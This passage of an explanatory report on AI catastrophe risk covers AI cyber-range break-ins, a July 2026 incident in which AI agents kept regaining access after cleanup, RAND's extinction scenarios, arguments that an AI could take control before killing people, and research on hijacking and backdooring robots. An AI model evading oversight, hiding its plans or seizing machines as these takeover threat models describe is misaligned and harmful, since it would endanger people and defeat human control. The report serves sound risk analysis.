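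AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. It took five months to design and build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Range | Model | Runs in which it took over the network |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
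| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
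| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run. At the median cost, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs, and an AI could start them all on the same day if it had enough chips. No human organisation could assemble thousands of expert hacking teams that quickly.

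But the range was in some ways easier to attack than a well-run company. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders. Its designers had also made a mistake that let the models reach protected services more directly than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards its results as a lower limit on what the models can do.

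The Kimi K3 result comes from a joint assessment by the UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 is less capable than the best closed models, but its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it. OpenAI could end the July incident by shutting down its own model, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so agents running on one would be much harder to stop.

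### From networks to machinery

People have damaged or switched off machinery through its control computers without help from AI, and two of these attacks are useful for judging what an AI might achieve.

The first is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. The attack also needed a person's help, because the plant's control network was not connected to the internet. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an insider recruited by Dutch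 intelligence had helped get the worm into the plant.

The second attack was carried out remotely, on 23 December 2015. Hackers whom the US and Ukrainian governments link to Russia took over control computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and disconnected about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. The hackers had been inside the companies' networks for months. They also disabled equipment that operators needed to restore power remotely, so the companies sent crews to the substations to switch it back on by hand. Everyone had electricity again within about six hours, but the control centres were still not fully working two months later.

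AI can now carry out much of the digital work behind such attacks, at least in a laboratory. The consulting firm Booz Allen built a small model of a manufacturing plant with real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, and had several AI models attack it. The AI models met all eight of the firm's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). One reached the control equipment from outside the network in just over 16 minutes, and in the last test a model took control of the arm and moved it. One model could have sent commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings, as Stuxnet did.

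The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, so they didn't need the extraordinary skill that went into Stuxnet. However, they had to wait for human approval before anything physical happened. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so its results call for some caution.

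Planning an attack is easier than carrying it out. The security company Frenos had ten models plan attacks on simulated water and power systems, and the three best produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. But models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos says the study doesn't show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

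Outside the laboratory, the physical damage of 2026 came from attacks that nobody has publicly attributed to AI. In the six months before October, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. In France, hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires. An attacker who broke into Mexican government networks used Anthropic's Claude to map the systems and find a route towards a water utility's controls, but there is no evidence that the attacker reached them. The Jakarta Post also mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't describe any physical damage.

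### Repairing the damage and keeping control

Digital attacks can begin in minutes and spread with few resources, but the Ukrainian crews undid most of what the hackers had done within hours. This was fairly easy because the substations still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. A more automated grid might take longer to restore. In a 2025 survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, about half of the incidents were detected within a day, but 19% took over a month to repair fully, according to SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025). Most of these attackers were probably not trying to make recovery as hard as possible.

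An attacker can also target the repair work. In December 2016, hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that they had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power by hand would damage the grid. That part of the attack failed because the hackers made mistakes.

Some physical damage is also much harder to reverse than an open switch. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending it commands through a computer. A large power transformer can take more than a year to replace, so an attack that destroyed many of them at once could leave whole regions short of electricity for a long time. An AI could attack a thousand sites as easily as ten if they shared a weakness, and there are a limited number of repair crews. Hospitals, water pumps and food supplies all depend on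 electricity, so this is a plausible route to severe damage without robots. But it goes well beyond anything that AI agents or human hackers have done so far. Power grids also use many kinds of equipment, and an attack that works on one kind may not work on another.

Lasting control is harder still, because an attacker loses it when the owners change the passwords, rebuild the machines or disconnect them. The July agents showed some ability to recover from such measures. On 8 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared package store after an earlier intrusion. The rebuild erased an older message board, but agents had set up a new one by the end of the day. On 19 July, agents using a different model regained administrator access with keys left by earlier agents. Cleaning up a system while the agents are still running may therefore achieve little. The agents lost access for good only when OpenAI shut down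 the models and removed the package store.

These agents weren't trying to keep control of anything, and it's hard to say how an AI with that aim would compare. It would probably plan further ahead, attract less attention and try to run on computers its developer couldn't switch off. But it might face developers who had kept their safeguards on and were watching for an escape, which OpenAI and AISI did not watch for closely enough in July. The evidence for takeover by digital means is therefore much weaker than the evidence for break-ins, and the incidents provide little evidence about extinction.

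The Ukrainian attack also shows how a robot army could prolong a blackout. The hackers could lock operators out of their computers, but they couldn't stop a crew from driving to a substation and switching the power back on. Armed robots at the gate could have kept the crew out for as long as the robots kept working.

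## RAND's attempt to describe how an AI could cause extinction

A long blackout could kill a great many people and still leave survivors in every country. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to work out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone. All three were researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

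Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. To try to prove themselves wrong, they took three dangers that many people see as threats to the whole species (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and asked how an AI might exploit each one and whether anyone would survive. They set aside whether an AI would have a motive to try. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but Vermeer doubts that such estimates are much use for policy.

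This approach partly answers a common complaint about predictions of AI doom. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments. One convincing scenario would have falsified RAND's hypothesis. But ruling out three scenarios does little to confirm it, because a fourth could still be convincing. It is also hard to show anything "conclusively" about machines that don't exist yet.

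### Why killing almost everyone is not enough

The researchers counted only the death of every human. Vermeer's reason is that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Killing all but a few thousand people is much harder than it sounds. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave

$$8.3\ \text{billion} \times (1 - 0.9999) = 830{,}000\ \text{people}.$$

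A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave 83 million, about the population of Germany. It would have to kill about 99.9999% to leave several thousand.

But survivors would not all be in one place, and some groups might be too small to last. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has already died out, and say that anyone who infers the second from the first must state their biological and technological assumptions. The RAND researchers also accept that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. They think the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived at first, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes their report at length. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on possible causes, notes that some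 past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. But such events are rare, so survivors might have a very long time to recover.

An AI trying to kill the survivors would first have to find them. If 830,000 people remained, spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, there would be about one person for every 160 square kilometres. An army of a million robots would outnumber them, but it would have to search whole continents with few working roads, power lines or repair shops.

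### Nuclear war

The RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, although these may seem the most obvious means for a digital-only system to kill on a huge scale, because the missiles already exist.

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched them all, it couldn't target everyone directly or irradiate all the world's usable farmland. He also considers nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Even if an AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, it would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, but much less ash than that could still ruin most harvests. His stronger argument is that people are so numerous and live in so many places that some would probably find enough to eat.

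A Lancet commission on threats to global health disagreed in October 2026, concluding that nuclear war could lead to human extinction by 2100 through the famine that might follow, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. The commission considered this unlikely. It selected threats partly by how many years of healthy life people might lose, which is a good way to compare disasters but doesn't show whether the last few thousand people would die. RAND's analysis, which nobody can test, addresses that question more directly.

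The researchers considered three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a role in its decisions. An AI might deceive the people in charge, either with propaganda about an adversary or with false technical data, such as a fake warning of an attack. Or it might gain unauthorised control, which the researchers expect it would do by hacking rather than by physically reaching the weapons. According to the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers concluded that strict safeguards make this impossible "at present", but that it could become possible if governments bring AI models into the decision chain.

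None of these routes requires a robot. If an AI managed to start a nuclear war, it would cause enormous damage using weapons and launch crews that humans supplied. Robots would matter afterward, if the AI wanted to kill the survivors.

### Disease

The researchers found it harder to dismiss disease as an extinction threat. Vermeer writes that they considered it a plausible one. The report says, more cautiously, that they couldn't determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

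The RAND researchers thought that an AI could probably find a way to kill nearly everyone who became infected. However, some communities would avoid infection by cutting themselves off once they realised what was happening. These survivors would be in addition to the 830,000 in the calculation above, which assumes that everyone becomes infected. The AI would then need to get the disease into the isolated communities or kill them in some other way.

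By this point, the dead would include the people who run power stations and data centres, which would be a problem for the AI. The researchers think the infrastructure that AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make about AI risk, includes a sceptic who expects AI to become superintelligent before it can sustain itself. In this sceptic's view, if such an AI brought down civilisation, it would shut down too, and some humans would survive.

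The AI would also need help at the start. The researchers say that the physical work would require either humans or "generally capable robotics", and humans oversee and carry out the attack they describe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, told Scripps News that he can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into doing the work. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that such work is so intricate that it would more likely fail. Using robots would not obviously make it easier, because Xing doubts that the work would succeed at all, but it would remove the risk that a human helper becomes suspicious and calls the police.

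### Heat

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks people would survive ordinary climate change by moving to places where they could still live, even the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He says a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans.

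The researchers call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and add that it is unclear what role an AI would play. The danger comes from the gases, which a human government with the same aim could in principle also make.

Unlike a missile or a disease, extreme heat would affect mountain villages and remote islands without anyone having to find them. Some people might hold out in cooled shelters, but they would need power and food for a very long time. The hard part for an AI would be making enough of the chemicals. The comparison with plastic shows that the world's industry can handle such quantities, but making that much plastic takes a huge number of factories and workers, and nobody is trying to stop them. An AI would need a large chemical industry to work for it while regulators, scientists and its own workforce failed to realise why. Lee raised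 the same difficulty about secretly building an army.

The researchers list three minimum requirements for this scenario: organising the manufacturing, hiding what is going on, and having extinction as an objective. They don't include surviving without human maintainers, which makes sense because the gases would continue to heat the planet after the AI's power failed. But this doesn't fit well with their general conclusion that an AI also needs to be able to survive without people. If the heat alone killed everyone, an AI that didn't care about its own future wouldn't need that ability.

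The researchers also point out that an attacker could combine methods, so that no single method would have to kill as many people. This would leave fewer survivors, but an AI that combined disease with nuclear weapons would still have to find the people who had escaped both.

### Four capabilities

The researchers concluded from the three cases that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction.

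| What the AI would need | Digital-only system | What a robot army would add |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Could have it | Nothing |
| Control of key physical systems | Could get some through hacking or through the people who operate them | Could seize sites and operate equipment directly |
| The ability to persuade and deceive people, and to stay hidden | Could have it, though every helper might expose it | Less need for helpers, but the army itself is hard to hide |
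| The ability to survive without human maintainers | Only until the power fails or an essential part breaks | Could provide it, if the robots can repair the infrastructure and each other |

Whether an AI would have to aim for extinction to cause it is open to dispute. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. In a well-known thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, however, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The AI isn't hostile to people, but they die because they are in the way or because it uses up what they need to live.

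The two claims are compatible because Bostrom's AI uses none of RAND's three methods. It would already have an enormous industry that runs without humans, so it would have met the fourth requirement before anyone died. An AI with that much physical power might cause extinction without aiming to. Another sceptic in *Why They Disagree* argues that Earth lacks the energy and materials for such runaway growth. That may be a good argument that an AI couldn't convert the entire planet, but industry could make Earth uninhabitable long before reaching that limit.

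For an AI without such an industry, the outcome would depend heavily on its aim. If it only wanted people to stop interfering, it would have little reason to look for a few families in the mountains once every government had collapsed. It would probably take over and stop there, or do severe damage but fall short of takeover if its own power failed first.

A digital-only system could most easily meet the second and third requirements, but only in part. Running a chemical industry is much harder than turning off a substation, and hiding a plot against humanity would require more committed helpers than any AI is known to have found. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed AI systems scheming and deceiving.

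Robots matter most for the fourth requirement. Vermeer includes it because, after society started to collapse, an AI would still have to track down isolated survivors while keeping its own computers running. Human helpers could do both jobs for a while, but they would be among the people it had to kill. The RAND study doesn't depend on exactly how many people or machines it would take to keep an AI's industry running. Even a short period without power could end the AI's campaign.

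### If control comes first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, objects that RAND's researchers give no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. The researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. This is a fair criticism of any confident conclusion that humans would survive, but it also makes the danger harder to assess, since an unknown method could get around any obstacle.

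The Observatory's more important argument is that an AI could take control of humanity first and cause extinction afterwards. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country to take it over. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands. Once an AI had gained control in the same way, the Observatory argues, it could take any length of time to cause extinction. The article's defender says in a comment under it that the AI would have "billions of years". The AI could also use any means, such as ordering some people to kill others or getting a small group to build weapons under a false pretext.

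Rotterdam shows how few deaths it can take to make a country surrender, but Germany had already invaded with troops, tanks and aircraft, and it threatened to bomb other cities. The 0.01% figure also leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the invasion. After the surrender, Germany governed the country with its own forces and with Dutch officials and police, so Rotterdam is a poor example of control without people or robots on the ground. Germany lost control within five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI that wanted permanent control of the whole world would have to make sure that nobody was left to liberate it.

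The Dutch also expected most of their people to survive surrender, so an AI that intended to kill everyone would have to hide its plan until resistance was hopeless. The Observatory suggests that it might manipulate the media so thoroughly that people wouldn't resist.

One commenter accuses the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND deliberately studied methods of extinction and never claimed that a nuclear war would be acceptable. Another asks for a concrete example of how an AI would do it. The first complaint is only partly fair, because a study of extinction should consider control if control makes killing everyone easier. The request for an example is harder to answer, because the Observatory describes what an AI could do after gaining control in more detail than how it would gain it. It mentions hacking, persuasion and hiring people with stolen money, the same methods Karnofsky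 and Ord rely on.

The evidence is also easy to misread because people use "loss of control" for very different things. A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), uses it for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and calls such risks "increasingly plausible". The break-in at Hugging Face arguably fits this definition. The Observatory uses the term for a much more extreme situation, in which an AI rules a population and can do what it likes with it. Escaping oversight could be an AI's first step towards that, but it would still have most of the work to do. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios says they would first have to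 get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

An AI could meet any of those conditions while still depending on humans to survive, which is the biggest difference the Observatory's argument makes. In RAND's scenario, the AI has to finish killing people while the infrastructure it runs on is failing. An AI that already ruled the world could keep the power stations staffed and take as long as it liked. It could wait until every community was within reach, so isolated survivors would be much less of an obstacle. Billions of years is still an odd assumption, because the AI would have to put down every rebellion and keep replacing its hardware for that whole time.

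The disagreement also affects what people should do now. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the risk is highly uncertain. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The Observatory calls a "wait and see" approach irresponsible. Vermeer's first three measures would make particular methods of killing harder for anyone to use, but they would do much less against an AI that had already taken over the governments that enforce them.

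Even an AI in control would eventually be left with a last group of human helpers. People have carried out genocides because they expected to survive them, but these helpers would not expect to survive if they understood the plan. They would also be the people maintaining the AI. It could kill them and accept that it would soon shut down, but most goals would give it a reason to keep running. It would then need machines to replace them, and would have a strong reason to keep people alive until it had those machines. With control and enough time, it could order people to build the machines.

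## Taking over robots that people already own

A misaligned AI might not have to build a robot army. People already own millions of machines that can move and connect to a network, and an AI that can break into a company's computers may be able to break into these too. It could gain control of robots within hours, without having to build a factory or get a permit for one.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues examine this route in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), a RAND paper that shares two authors with the extinction study. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary that uses AI. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, because it might both hack the robots and direct them.

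Millions of robots are reportedly in use today, including self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. One estimate, which adds up market figures and projections for mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, gives a total for this decade far larger than the US government's civilian and military workforce. That total is a reasonable measure of how many machines officials would have to oversee, but a poor measure of military strength, because a hobby drone or a delivery cart can't replace a soldier.

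Vermeer and colleagues leave out robots that a hostile country builds for war. They are concerned with robots that already work inside homes, warehouses and ports, where they could do harm from within, like disloyal employees. They expect different harms depending on who takes control:

| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
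| Individuals | Stalk people and their families, extort money | Occasional assaults | One attack with mass casualties | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalk or threaten rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with mass casualties |
| Hostile states | Stalk or threaten leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

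The table has no separate row for a misaligned AI. Elsewhere in the paper, Vermeer and colleagues put it on the same level as hostile states because it could coordinate large-scale attacks. But the entries for insurgency and general warfare describe humans, AI and robots fighting together, so we can learn little from them about an AI that has robots but no human allies.

### An attack on two ports

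The paper's main example is an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks in the area. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be at risk from the blasts, fires and chemicals. The attack also damages a significant part of the country's oil refining and disrupts a third of its container shipping capacity.

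Blocking the roads is the easier part, because it requires only the vehicles. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the affected junctions and held up traffic. Blowing up the tanks requires explosives, which delivery robots don't normally carry. Someone would have to make or steal the explosives and load them, and Vermeer and colleagues don't explain who. An AI would need human helpers or robots with good hands, and a place where nobody was watching.

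Even if everything worked, the result would be a regional disaster, much smaller than a great war. To cause severe damage in the sense used here, an AI would have to hit many such places at once, before people elsewhere switched their machines off. Vermeer and colleagues also mention that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore the ports, a problem that would get worse as robots spread.

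### What researchers have done to real robots

The largest takeover so far was an accident. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as if he owned them (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to a post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, his access covered the robots' movements, microphones and cameras, and DJI has since fixed the flaw.

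Another researcher found a similar flaw in Shark vacuums. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that he bought two and used one to take control of the other. In 24 hours he also saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million Shark vacuums on the network, and about 674,000 of them sent replies linked to the command feature. He didn't try to control those, and the company fixed the problem in July 2026. A vacuum cleaner can't do much harm, but both cases show that one mistake by a manufacturer can expose a whole fleet, so an attacker doesn't always have to break into robots one at a time.

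Humanoids are more worrying. Most of the published research concerns the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, whose robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of four Unitree models, two humanoids and two robot dogs. Their published demonstration only made a robot restart. They said that infected robots could infect others nearby and give an attacker "an army of robots", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected robot dog models.

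Three months later, a team from the Chinese security company Darknavy showed recordings of attacks on real robots at a hacker conference in Hamburg. They steered Unitree's G1 humanoid by radio without its password, and made one punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword, as heise's *39C3* reports. They also took over a G1's computer by giving a carefully worded sentence to the language model that interprets its voice commands. Qu claims in *Skynet Starter Kit* that combining this trick with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service gave the team complete control over any Unitree robot connected to the internet. Coordinating thousands of them remained theoretical.

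In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over a G1 wirelessly. He reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also got one hacked robot to attack the next, which Makris and Finisterre had only said was possible. But Paganini (2026) points out in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme tested this on just two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread. Unitree had already blocked part of the attack in July, and in September it released software that reportedly blocks the rest, though Laflamme hasn't checked it.

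Attackers can also target the AI model that steers a robot. At a robotics conference in October 2026, researchers showed they could hide a dangerous behaviour in such a model by tampering with a small part of its training data. The model looked normal in security checks, but one word made a real robot attack a dummy hand with a toy knife. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the method worked almost every time across several robot models. Robots that run on language models can also be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to make a model ignore its safety training. *Embodied AI* reviews research suggesting that an attacker could use jailbreaks to make a robot deliberately collide with people.

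A new public database gives some idea of how common such flaws are. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the database's 255 records about robots describe weaknesses that someone could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 have a confirmed fix. These records cover flaws that people looked for and published, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of all robots are open to attack.

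All these attackers were people, and nobody has publicly shown an AI taking over a fleet of robots by itself. But AI is already good at finding security flaws. Laflamme spent about three months on one type of robot, while an AI with thousands of copies could study every manufacturer's products at the same time.

### How long a stolen fleet would last

Suppose that a country has 100,000 humanoids and that each can work for two hours on a full charge. The 100,000 figure is five times the estimated 20,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, but it may not be far off, since Koetsier reports that shipments have grown by more than 400% in a year. The Darknavy team said that Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s by the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 20,000.

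If an AI seized all 100,000 with full batteries, it would have 200,000 hours of robot work, as much as 25,000 people do in an eight-hour day. It would probably get much less. If its attack worked on half of the robots and their batteries were half full on average, it would have

$$50{,}000\ \text{robots} \times 1\ \text{hour} = 50{,}000\ \text{robot-hours},$$

or one day's work by 6,250 people. Even that assumes the robots are as quick and skilful as people, which today's humanoids are not.

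The robots would also be too spread out to gather on foot. A robot that walks at 5 kilometres an hour and has an hour of charge can cover only 5 kilometres. Without trucks to carry them, 50,000 robots scattered across a country would remain in thousands of small, separate groups.

Recharging would get around this and wouldn't take much electricity. If each robot uses 500 watts while it works and needs an hour to recharge, all 100,000 working in rotation would draw about 33 megawatts on average, less than many data centres. But the owners of the buildings where the robots recharge can cut the power.

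A blackout would make recharging even harder. Ukrainian crews needed about six hours to restore power in 2015. An AI would need three fully charged robots to keep one working at a substation gate for that long without recharging, although a robot that mostly stood still would last longer. With ten on duty at each gate, 100,000 robots could guard about 3,300 substations for six hours, if they were all nearby. That could seriously delay repairs. However, a G1 weighs only about 40 kilograms and can't lift much, so police or a crew with a truck could probably force their way past a group of unarmed ones.

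Vehicles would often be more useful to an attacker than humanoids. An electric car weighs around two tonnes and can travel hundreds of kilometres on one charge, though it can't open a door or repair anything. Small drones can get over fences, but most can fly for less than an hour and carry very little. An AI that combined different machines could make up for some of these weaknesses, but it would have to break into products from many companies. Shared software makes this easier. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, confirms that the flaw Makris and Finisterre found affected four Unitree models.

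The AI would also need to stay in contact with its robots to control them directly. A large AI model normally runs in a data centre, so authorities could cut many robots off from it by shutting down mobile networks, though this would severely disrupt life for everyone else. Vermeer and colleagues think a robot that can't run a large model on board is probably less useful to an attacker. But a robot that lost contact could still run a simple program the AI had loaded in advance, such as one that makes it walk to a certain place and obstruct anyone who comes near.

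The robots would also break down. If 1% of the remaining robots failed each day and nobody repaired them, half would be out of action after 69 days. The AI would need spare parts from manufacturers that would have strong reasons to stop supplying them, and robots or people to install the parts.

Long before that, the owners would react. Most people can switch off a robot, take out its battery or shut it in a room. An attacker with full control might disable a stop button that works through software, and some flaws let an attacker lock out the operator. INCIBE has described such a flaw in the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces. No fix had been reported when Modern Robotics & A.I. covered it in December 2026. Robots in empty warehouses at night would be harder to stop.

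But people would notice a violent takeover quickly. It took nine days to work out whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, while a robot that attacked its owner would be in the news the same day. Other owners would then switch off their robots, including many the AI had not yet used. A seized fleet is therefore best suited to a single surprise attack. It could contribute to severe damage, but it would be poor at holding a country or hunting survivors over months or years.

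An AI could avoid much of this by waiting. Remote software updates are now standard for humanoids, according to CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, so an AI that controlled a manufacturer's update system could reach all of its connected robots while they kept working normally. Their owners would keep charging and repairing them, and would buy more. If people came to rely on robots to run hospitals, farms and power grids, governments might hesitate to switch them all off because doing so would cause great harm. An AI might then have a realistic chance of keeping control, though it would need to hide its plans for years.

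### Making robots harder to turn against people

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards in a pyramid. The base is safe design, which means a robot should cope with faults and, if it can no longer work, move somewhere it can wait without causing harm. The next layer is security, which is meant to keep attackers away from the machine and its software. The top layer is law, including liability for manufacturers, required standards and, for the most dangerous cases, bans.

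They prefer specialised robots to general ones, and would give each machine only the abilities its job requires. An attacker who hacks a robot vacuum cleaner can't give it hands by installing new software. Limits that exist only in software are much weaker. The Darknavy team spent two weeks breaking the protection on a cheaper version of the G1 and unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled. But people want humanoids because one machine could do many jobs, and a household or factory might have to buy several specialised robots instead.

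They suggest possible security rules, such as allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station, and blocking wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers. They also suggest a secure channel through which humans could redirect or shut down a robot. These rules would make hijacking harder, but requiring wired updates could delay urgent repairs, and the shutdown channel would be an attractive target. An AI that stole its keys could shut down robots that people needed or prevent people from shutting down others.

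Vermeer and colleagues think the most dangerous combination is a robot that moves easily, has skilful hands and carries a computer powerful enough to run AGI. They would ban civilian robots of this kind from carrying weapons, and might keep them out of some sensitive places. They also suggest that governments could ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots. That would be expensive, because general models let robots learn new tasks without special programming. Vermeer and colleagues admit that few restrictions, if any, come without an economic cost. Bans are also hard to enforce when there are millions of machines to inspect, and some companies would follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

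The US restrictions of July 2026 show how hard it is to cover the right machines. They bar new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, robot dogs and robot vacuum cleaners, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. But they exclude connected cars, drones and rail vehicles, the main machines in the port example, though separate US rules restrict Chinese connected cars and foreign-made drones. The ban also doesn't affect existing products, according to National Law Review's *FCC Widens Tech Crackdown to Humanoid Robots and Power Inverters* (2026). The research firm IDC estimates that the ban will cut US humanoid revenue by 58%, according to a headline on Koetsier's website. Buying American wouldn't guarantee security either, since the Vision 60's maker is based in Philadelphia.

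Testing AI models before release may also miss the danger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model gains when someone connects it to sensors and actuators. A developer might test a model as a chatbot and find it safe, and a robot manufacturer might later use it to control a robot. *Position* argues that companies along the supply chain must cooperate to manage this risk. *Embodied AI* also recommends mandatory testing and certification of the finished robots, and clearer rules on who is liable when they cause harm. These measures work best when someone openly puts a model in a robot. If an AI hijacks a fleet, nobody will have tested that AI with those robots.

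Vermeer and colleagues want governments to act soon, because it is easier to change designs before people have bought millions of robots. Unitree, for example, told the Darknavy team that it could close the hole in the G1's radio control only in its next generation of hardware, which leaves the robots it has already sold open to the same attack.

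## What drones and ground robots have achieved in Ukraine

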